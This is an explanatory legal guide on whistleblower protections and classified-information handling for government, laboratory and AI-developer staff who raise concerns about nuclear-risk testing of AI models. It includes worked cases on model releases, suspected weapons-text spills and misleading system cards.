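The statute covers only those DOE contractors and subcontractors that DOE has indemnified under section 170(d) of the Act, which deals with liability for nuclear accidents, and it excludes contractors in the naval reactor program. OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Nuclear Industry Workers*, a fact sheet from the Labor Department agency that handles these complaints, describes the coverage more broadly, as applying to DOE contractors and subcontractors. The companies that run the weapons laboratories should qualify, but a firm that supplies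 software may not.

The last protection, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers employees of federal contractors and grantees generally. They may report gross mismanagement of a federal contract, a gross waste of federal funds, a related violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The recipients include any member of Congress, representatives of its committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, the Justice Department, courts, and managers responsible for investigating misconduct.

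That list is much longer than the one for classified disclosures, and most of the people on it have no right to Restricted Data. Congress addressed this by specifying that section 4712 gives nobody a new right to disclose classified information. An employee can tell any member of Congress that her laboratory wasted money on a worthless test, but she can show the evidence only to someone legally allowed to have it.

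Section 4712 has the strongest remedies. An employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general. If the agency denies relief or has not ruled within 210 days of her complaint, she can normally sue her employer and ask for a jury trial. Her employer can't make her sign away these rights. A government official's request doesn't excuse retaliation unless the official had authority to order it and left the employer no choice.

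A tester who reports to the Inspector General may meet the requirements of several of these laws with one disclosure. If her employer retaliates, she may still have to choose between them, because Part 708 generally bars a complaint if she has already pursued certain other remedies over the same facts. DOE's summary of whistleblower protections also lists worker safety and health rules, which would seldom matter in a software test.

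### Developers that work with DOE

A developer's employee who works on a paid DOE contract has nearly the same protections as a laboratory employee. Section 4712 applies directly. Part 708 applies if her company sells goods or services for work directly related to activities at a DOE site, and a test on a commercial cloud might not meet that condition. Section 5851 probably does not apply unless DOE has indemnified the company.

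The parties have not published the terms of NNSA's partnership with Anthropic, so the partnership may not be a contract of this kind. National laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, in which the partners share staff, equipment and results but the government buys nothing. Federal law distinguishes these agreements from procurement contracts. Whether the contractor laws cover a developer's staff under an unpaid agreement varies from one law to another.

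The Department of Energy (DOE) program for classified disclosures is the best candidate for protecting an AI company's employees who raise concerns. Part 1044 defines a contractor as any entity that has made an agreement with the government to perform under "a contract, license or other agreement", which seems to cover an unpaid test. But the employee must also be engaged in DOE's defense activities, which the rule defines with a list that includes producing, testing and transporting nuclear weapons but not testing chatbots. However, in the introduction to the 2001 rule, DOE wrote that it considered all departmental activities involving classified information or Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information to be defense activities.

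On that reading, a cleared Anthropic engineer who worked with NNSA's graded answers would qualify. A colleague who only built the classifier would qualify if NNSA's risk indicators were Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, but perhaps not if they were another kind of controlled information. The type of information is a strange basis for deciding whether somebody can be fired. A court could also read the statute, which mentions only contractors, more narrowly than DOE does.

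Part 708 almost certainly does not cover an unpaid agreement, because a contractor must be "a seller of goods or services". Section 5851 is nearly as unlikely to apply. Section 4712 covers contractors and grantees, and a company that tests its model with NNSA under an unpaid agreement appears to be neither.

A developer may, however, hold some other federal contract. Under section 4712, reports of mismanagement and lawbreaking must concern a federal contract or grant, but reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety need not. An employee of a company that sells chatbot subscriptions to a civilian agency could therefore argue that the section protects her when she reports a dangerous nuclear result from a test unrelated to the subscriptions. The wording supports her, but an employer would reply that Congress was protecting the government's contracts, not regulating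 everything a contractor does. A parallel law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, raises the same question for defense contractors.

The Commerce Department's testing agreements with developers are even further removed from DOE's program. An employee who learns of a nuclear concern through one of these agreements would probably have to rely on section 4712 or state law.

### Developers with no government agreement

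Many people who know that a model has given worrying answers about nuclear weapons work on products, security or policy at companies with no relevant government agreement. No federal whistleblower law covers AI workers generally, but federal law protects people who report particular offenses, such as fraud on investors. It also protects employees from liability for giving a trade secret confidentially to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected crime. Neither protection authorizes anyone to receive Restricted Data.

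California has gone furthest in filling the gap. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law.

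SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a problem that DOE's program mostly does not cover. For example, a safety researcher may know that NNSA rated a model's results as worrying when her company announces that government experts found no cause for concern. She can report the announcement to the attorney general, but she can't attach NNSA's rating if it is classified, because SB 53 does not permit anyone to disclose classified information and could not override federal law.

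SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents, but a general California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects them if they report violations of law to the government. SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. Because that channel is an ordinary company system, typing a suspected weapon detail into it could spread classified information further.

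A covered employee in California can lawfully report a concern involving Restricted Data to DOE's Inspector General and be protected for doing so. The Inspector General may receive Restricted Data, and SB 53 protects a report to "a federal authority". An uncleared engineer who finds a suspicious reply in a chat log can also lawfully report it to the Inspector General, wherever he lives, because section 227 only forbids communicating Restricted Data to people who are not authorized to receive it. His protection at work, however, varies by state.

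New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not appear to contain a whistleblower section. A general state law, Labor Law section 740, protects employees who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers reports to a supervisor or a public body, but employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. Like SB 53, section 740 does not authorize disclosure of classified information.

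Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The act does not appear to have become law. As introduced, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover reports to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers.

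The bill would close most of the gap in protection for developer staff, because it would protect them regardless of their job or any government contract. It would not authorize anyone to receive Restricted Data. A developer's employee could safely tell any member of Congress that the company had ignored a nuclear warning, but could share the contents of the warning only with someone cleared to receive them.

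### Clearances and intelligence offices

An employer can remove a cleared employee without firing her if the government suspends her clearance, because she can't do her job without it. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision.

50 U.S.C. 3341(j) forbids officials to revoke or deny a clearance in retaliation for certain lawful disclosures. It covers contractors' employees as well as federal staff. Employees can make protected disclosures to recipients who include supervisors in their chain of command and inspectors general, but a disclosure to an unauthorized person doesn't qualify as lawful. An employee can appeal to the head of the agency. The agency wins if it shows that it would probably have made the same decision without the disclosure, and the reviewers must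 give the utmost deference to its view of the threat to national security.

Different rules apply to intelligence work. DOE's intelligence office, which is part of the intelligence community, might take an interest in what foreign users ask a model. Section 4712 excludes that office and most disclosures by its contractors' employees about its activities. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects contractors' employees who report violations of law, mismanagement or abuse of authority to supervisors, inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees. But it names only certain agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and covers others if the president has designated them, so an employee of DOE's intelligence office would need to ask whether it applies to her before relying on it.

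Intelligence staff can also send Congress an "urgent concern" through an inspector general. The U.S. Code defines this as a false statement to Congress, retaliation, or a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. A report that an intelligence office had hidden a model's alarming answers could qualify. The definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy, such as a complaint that the government should not work with AI companies.

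### Channels and protections by type of worker

An employee may fit more than one row of this table. In the third column, "classified information" means information for which the particular recipient has both a need to know and the clearance or other legal authority to receive it.

| Worker | Channel | Permitted content | Protection against retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA employee | DOE Inspector General | Classified information, by secure means | 5 U.S.C. 2302; 10 U.S.C. 6242 for defense work |
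| NNSA employee | Press or public | Unclassified information only | 5 U.S.C. 2302, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure |
| Laboratory contractor's employee in defense work | Inspector General, FBI, members of overseeing committees and their cleared staff | Classified information, after the Inspector General's guidance | 10 U.S.C. 6242 |
| Laboratory contractor's employee | Employer, DOE officials, any member of Congress | Unclassified information; classified information only if the recipient is authorized | Part 708; 41 U.S.C. 4712; 42 U.S.C. 5851 for reports to the employer of Atomic Energy Act violations |
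| Developer's employee on a paid DOE contract | Inspector General, responsible DOE contract official | Classified information, by secure means | 41 U.S.C. 4712; 10 U.S.C. 6242 for defense work; Part 708 if the work relates to a DOE site |
| Developer's employee under an unpaid testing agreement | Inspector General | Classified information, by secure means | 10 U.S.C. 6242 arguably; 41 U.S.C. 4712 uncertain; Part 708 and 42 U.S.C. 5851 unlikely |
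| Developer's safety employee in California, no agreement | State attorney general or manager | Unclassified information only | SB 53 |
| Developer's safety employee in California, no agreement | Inspector General | Suspected Restricted Data, by secure means | SB 53 |
| Other developer's employee, no agreement | Inspector General | Suspected Restricted Data, by secure means | State law, if any; no general federal protection |
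| Contractor's employee at a covered intelligence agency | Supervisors, inspectors general, intelligence committees | Classified information, by secure means | 50 U.S.C. 3234 |
| Any cleared employee | Supervisors and inspectors general | Lawful disclosures only | 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), against loss of a clearance |
| Anyone | Private lawyer without clearance for the case | Unclassified information only | Depends on the employer and the state |

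## How to raise a concern without exposing the data

An employee's first message to the right recipient is often sent by ordinary phone or email. The working rule is to report what people did and leave the nuclear content where it is stored. For example, "The team skipped half of the test plan" describes conduct, while "The model answered the hard questions correctly" gives an evaluation result, which may be classified.

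DOE does not appear to have published advice on how to do this for AI tests. The rule is inferred from the limits on who may receive Restricted Data and from the no-comment policy.

### Writing the first message

Most concerns are about who acted, when, and what they were supposed to do, which can normally be described without any fact about a weapon. Evaluation results are harder to leave out because they are often the reason for the concern. For example, "The company ignored NNSA's warning" contains no weapon data, but it reveals that NNSA gave a warning. "The company did not complete the agreed steps before release" reveals less, because a company can skip steps whether the result was good or bad.

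Investigators also need to know where the evidence is. An employee can identify it by date, system or document number, but only if those details are unclassified. Even a document's existence can be classified, in which case Part 1045 allows DOE to refuse to confirm or deny it. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a Restricted Data document to show the classification of its title immediately before the title, so a "U" there means the title is unclassified even if the rest of the document is not. Document numbers and system names carry no such label, so the employee should ask a security officer or derivative classifier about them.

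Even an unclassified pointer to a classified record can be a problem if a newspaper publishes it, because the details that help the Inspector General find the record would also help anyone who wanted to steal it.

A laboratory employee may need a review even for a letter she is sure is harmless. UCOR's *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, a notice from a DOE cleanup contractor, tells staff that this covers unclassified documents too. It defines a classified subject area as any area for which classification guidance exists, which certainly includes nuclear weapons. Only a trained and appointed derivative classifier may do the review, and that person may work for the manager she is complaining about. She can avoid the problem by sending a message that has no subject at all:

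> I would like to report a concern that may involve classified information. Please tell me how to reach a cleared investigator securely.

Once she is in an approved room, she can write a full account on an approved system and put any secret details in a classified addendum, so investigators can share the rest more widely. She should not print the evidence and take it with her. Under Part 1045, output from a classified system needs a review unless it is already a properly marked final document or working paper. Even a marked copy must stay in approved storage.

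### Responding to a suspected spill

The most detailed public guidance is the Department of Energy's *Incidents of Security Concern* (2023), a procedure for staff at DOE headquarters. Laboratories have their own versions, and companies without a government agreement have none. The table extends the headquarters procedure to AI work.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Stop reading, and do not ask the model follow-up questions | Inferred |
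| Do not copy, forward, photograph or paraphrase the text | Inferred from the limits on sharing Restricted Data |
| Restrict access to the record, but do not delete it | Inferred; DOE gives the cleanup to the official who runs the inquiry |
| Report promptly to a security officer | Documented for headquarters staff |
| Use only unclassified words on an ordinary phone | Documented for headquarters staff |
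| Consult a classifier before writing about the incident | Documented for headquarters staff |
| Note who saw the text, and when | Inferred; DOE has to establish how far it spread |

Deleting the text is a mistake, though a tempting one, because copies remain on mail servers and backups and investigators will find it harder to learn who received them.

The headquarters guidelines on email show why speed matters. Suppose an employee sends a grader's note to three colleagues at 9 a.m., without encryption, and the message stays inside the department's firewall. If all three may see the note and technicians have cleaned the systems by 5 p.m., DOE treats the chance of compromise as remote. With encryption, the technicians would have until 9 a.m. the next day. If any of the three is not cleared to receive the note, DOE treats the compromise as confirmed, however fast the cleanup. DOE never treats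 the chance of compromise as remote when an email leaves the firewall.

DOE has five days to categorize a confirmed incident. If it is still unsure by then, it must use the more serious of its two categories. An inquiry officer then establishes what happened, who was responsible and whether that person has caused incidents before. Fast cleanup counts in the person's favor. DOE can issue security infractions to people with or without a clearance.

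A report can also fail to reach the right people inside the department. In September 2022, the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General received an allegation that someone had disclosed classified information at an unclassified NNSA meeting, which some people had joined by phone or video, and that senior managers in DOE's intelligence office had "buried" a report about it. According to Exchange Monitor, the inspectors did not substantiate the disclosure but found that staff had not properly reported the suspected incident. The Inspector General's *Alleged Disclosure of Sensitive Information at the Department of Energy* (2023) explains that if the manager of the headquarters incidents program never hears of a case, nobody assigns a qualified inquiry officer or tracks the case until it is closed. Every headquarters incident should get a tracking number, so an employee who reports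 one can reasonably ask whether theirs has one.

Reporting a spill does not protect the person who caused it. In a clearance case published by the Department of Energy (2026), a contractor suspended an employee's authority to classify documents in March 2024 for mishandling classified information. That August, DOE's local security office received a report that he was one of two people initially found responsible for a large spill. He disclosed a second incident when he answered the office's written questions. Lying would have been far worse, but anyone who has made such a mistake should talk to a lawyer early, without describing the data.

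### Reviews, challenges and other requests

Part 1045 offers several ways to question a classification.

| Procedure | Who can use it | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about policy | Anyone | Director, Office of Classification | DOE tries to answer within 60 days |
| Classification review | Anyone holding a document that may contain Restricted Data | A derivative classifier, or DOE's Office of Classification if the document is for publication | None, but 90 days if no guidance covers the subject |
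| Challenge | Anyone with access to Restricted Data | Their agency, or the Director, Office of Classification | 60 days for the agency's first response |
| Declassification proposal | Anyone | Director, Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security | None |
| Mandatory declassification review | Anyone | Director, Office of Classification | None for the first decision; the requester has 60 days to appeal |

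In a mandatory declassification review, DOE examines a particular classified document for possible release at someone's request. This process suits historians better than AI staff. DOE does not accept requests for technical designs of nuclear weapons, documents in pending litigation, or material that someone must submit for review under a nondisclosure agreement.

A challenge is the best option for an employee who has read a document and thinks its marking is wrong. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access are "encouraged and expected" to challenge improper classification. They can dispute the marking on one document or a topic in a classification guide. Their agency can decide only whether the guidance was applied correctly. If they dispute the guidance itself, the agency must send the challenge to DOE.

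If the agency's answer is unsatisfactory, or it has not answered after 180 days, the employee can appeal to the director of the Office of Classification and then to the head of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. She can also write to the director at any time without going through her agency, which could save her six months. The weakness is that both appeals stay inside DOE, and the first office is part of the second.

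The regulation forbids retribution against anyone who makes a challenge, as do the rules for companies with access permits. But Part 1045 has no procedure for an employee who suffers retribution anyway, so she would have to rely on the whistleblower laws.

An uncleared developer employee cannot bring a challenge because she has no access to Restricted Data. She can ask DOE a policy question but should leave out any suspicious text.

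### Publishing and finding a lawyer

The duty to have DOE review possible Restricted Data before public release extends beyond official reports. It could apply to a conference talk, an opinion article or a resignation letter that the writer plans to post online.

Oak Ridge Today (2017) reported that UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, would pay $120,000 after classified information appeared in presentations there. The information had stayed on the internal network, and uncleared people had seen it only briefly. DOE still considered the lapse significant because the laboratory had intended the material for public release and had not put it through the required reviews. DOE also criticized the laboratory's first inquiry as not thorough.

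Some nondisclosure agreements require people to submit their writing for approval, which is called prepublication review. Standard Form 312 has no general requirement to do this, but the agreement for access to the most closely held intelligence does, so employees should check what they signed. The rest of this advice is inferred. A writer should submit the complete text, including the title and pictures, before an editor or co-author sees it. If the draft might contain anything classified, she should write it on an approved system. She should submit it again after substantial editing, because putting two harmless facts in one sentence can create a classified association.

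Part 1045 has no procedure for finding or clearing a private lawyer, so this advice is inferred too. Lawyers who handle security clearance disputes or federal whistleblower cases are the most likely candidates. Nonprofit groups that represent whistleblowers, such as the Government Accountability Project, may be able to suggest one. The employee should ask whether the lawyer has worked on DOE cases and has ever held a Q clearance. Past clearance is a good sign, but DOE still has to authorize access for each case. The employee can ask the Inspector General's office how to request it.

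An employee's lawyer can often do most of the work without access to Restricted Data. A retaliation claim depends largely on what the employee reported, whom she told, and what her employer did next. She can usually describe those events without mentioning a weapon.

### Case 1: a company releases a model despite a bad result

A developer tests its model with NNSA under an unpaid agreement that requires the company to respond to the findings before release. A cleared engineer at the company learns in a secure room that the result was bad. Managers release the model without responding to the findings.

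NNSA's test manager is probably the fastest channel. He already knows the result, so the engineer only has to tell him, in a secure setting, that the company took none of the agreed steps. If nothing happens, or if she wants legal protection, she should contact DOE's Inspector General before telling anyone else:

> I work for a company that has an agreement with DOE. I am concerned that the company did not complete a required step before a recent decision. Some of the evidence may be classified. Please tell me how to report this securely and who else may receive the report.

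A message raising a concern should leave out the model's name, the word "nuclear" and any hint of how the test went. The employee should not brief uncleared board members, even though they could stop the release. A resignation post telling people not to trust a named model on a named subject would also be a mistake, since readers could easily work out the test result.

The Inspector General may have little power over a company's commercial decisions, so the model could stay on sale for months. The engineer's protection is also uncertain. DOE's program for classified disclosures arguably covers her, but its list of protected subjects does not include danger to the public, and breaking an agreement is not always a violation of law. Her position would be weaker still if the agreement had left the release decision entirely to the company.

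### Case 2: a public chatbot produces what looks like weapons design

An uncleared engineer at a company with no government agreement is reading customer logs when he finds a long, specific answer about a weapon. He cannot tell whether it is right.

He should not try to find out. Asking the chatbot again creates more text, and asking a former weapons designer invites an offense. He should have an administrator lock the record without opening it, and ask the company to keep that log out of the data it uses to train later models. Then he can tell the company's security officer, or the Inspector General if the company has nobody suitable:

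> I found text on a company system that may need a government classification review. I have not copied it or sent it to anyone, and the record is locked. Please tell me how a qualified person can examine it.

A cleared colleague who sees the same log has to be more careful. The no-comment policy may not strictly cover a private chat, but if she reacts with alarm to one answer and not to another, she reveals to an uncleared colleague which one matters. The company can reduce this problem by sending every suspicious answer through the same process, whether or not anybody thinks it is correct. If it wants to block the subject in the meantime, it should block a broad area rather than the exact detail.

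No official guidance covers this case, and some of the existing rules do not fit it. Part 1045 requires the company to protect the record at least as Secret Restricted Data while DOE decides whether it is classified, but the company has no approved storage for that. It should first ask DOE whether someone can collect the record or tell the company how to hold it. The customer still has a copy, and the engineer may never learn whether the answer was accurate, because telling him would be a disclosure.

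### Case 3: a system card contradicts what cleared staff know

A developer's new system card states that government experts found no cause for concern about nuclear risk. A cleared employee has read the full result and knows the statement is misleading.

She should first check how NNSA marked the summary it sent to the company. If NNSA approved that summary for public release, she can quote it to her colleagues and the argument is easy. If the result is classified, even "this sentence is false" would tell an uncleared reader roughly what NNSA found. She could write to the people in charge of the card:

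> Could someone with access to the full record please check the paragraph on government testing? Until then, I suggest we write "Government specialists have evaluated this model. We do not publish the results." We should use the same wording for every model.

Her request reveals less if the company already checks that paragraph in every card, which is a good reason to make the check routine.

Sending the card to DOE for classification review will not solve the problem, because the reviewers look for protected information and a sentence can be false without containing any. NNSA is better placed to object, because the company has misdescribed NNSA's work, and she can raise the matter with NNSA's test manager by secure means. After that, she can go to the Inspector General. In California, she can also report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, but she should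 first ask the Inspector General whether she may identify the sentence.

The company may reply that "no cause for concern" is an opinion, and a carefully vague sentence is hard to prove false. Even if the person raising the concern succeeds, readers will probably get neutral wording rather than the truth. Quietly changing a published model card could also draw attention to the result, so the company would do better to change the wording in all its cards at once.

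### Case 4: a classification seems to hide a failure

A laboratory runs a test badly and leaves half of the model's answers ungraded. A tester reads an internal memo about the failure. It is marked Secret and Restricted Data, but she sees nothing in it about weapons, and she suspects that her managers want to hide the failure.

She may be right, but careless marking is common. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2014) reviewed 231 documents and emails and found marking errors in 65% of them, such as the wrong classification or missing information about the source of the classification. At one NNSA site, a tool in the classified email system marked every message as Secret and Restricted Data, whatever it contained. The figures are old, but they are a good reason to start with a challenge rather than an accusation.

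A Restricted Data document must identify, on its front page, the person who classified it and the guide or source that person used. This gives her two questions that require no nuclear detail. She can send them by secure means to her laboratory's classification office or directly to DOE:

> I challenge the classification of the attached memo. Please tell me which topic in the cited guide applies, and whether the classifier is authorized in this subject. If only part of the memo is classified, please move that part to an addendum.

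Part 1045 lets agencies decide whether to mark each paragraph of a Restricted Data document separately, so someone challenging its classification may not be able to see which sentence caused the marking. The response to the challenge could show that they missed something.

If the answer is evasive, or she has evidence of a motive, she can go to the Inspector General. A report about who classified a document can succeed without mentioning its contents. In the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents*, an anonymous caller alleged that a Los Alamos employee had posed as a derivative classifier for over a year, and gave one document as an example. The inspectors identified problems and made four recommendations.

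Until an authorized official changes the marking, she has to protect the memo, however absurd that seems. She should not summarize it for uncleared colleagues or retype the "harmless" parts. The main risk is delay, since the laboratory may finish testing that model and move to the next before the process ends. If DOE finds that the memo contains one protected detail, she can still report the failure itself, because officials may not use secrecy to hide an administrative error.

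### Case 5: testing stops for political reasons and nobody announces it

After a quarrel between the White House and several AI companies, a laboratory stops testing the companies' models. DOE's website still describes the tests as active. A tester who works for the laboratory's contractor believes the public is being misled.

Her concern contains almost no nuclear information, so she can say more in unclassified words than anyone in the other cases. She should still have a derivative classifier check her draft, because a program's schedule can be sensitive. A suitable version would be:

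> DOE publicly describes its testing of commercial AI models as active. My team has done no testing since March, and managers gave us no technical reason for stopping. I am concerned that the public description is misleading.

She can send this to the Inspector General, the Government Accountability Office or a member of Congress. The message does not guess at anyone's motives, because she probably cannot prove a claim like "They stopped because the president was angry", and a manager could use it to discredit the rest. She should also leave out any list of models the laboratory has not tested and any remark connecting the timing to a model's results.

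Stopping the tests may be a lawful policy decision, which whistleblower laws generally do not let employees contest. A misleading public statement is a stronger basis for a report, and a false statement to a congressional committee would be stronger still. Money spent on an idle program might count as gross waste. If DOE had said nothing, the employee might have no wrongdoing to report, because officials do not appear to have a general duty to announce that such tests have ended.

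She may also lose the protection of Part 708. The rule that the Department of Energy withdrew in July 2026 would have ended Part 708 on July 13, 2027, unless the department extended it. Foley notes that DOE had set no date for deciding on the identical proposal. The statutes that protect contractor employees would remain, but she should check whether Part 708 is still in force before relying on it.

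A developer knows whether it still gives its models to the government. Unless its agreement or a classification rule forbids it, the developer can publish this sentence in each system card where it is true: "The US government has not tested this model for nuclear risk."
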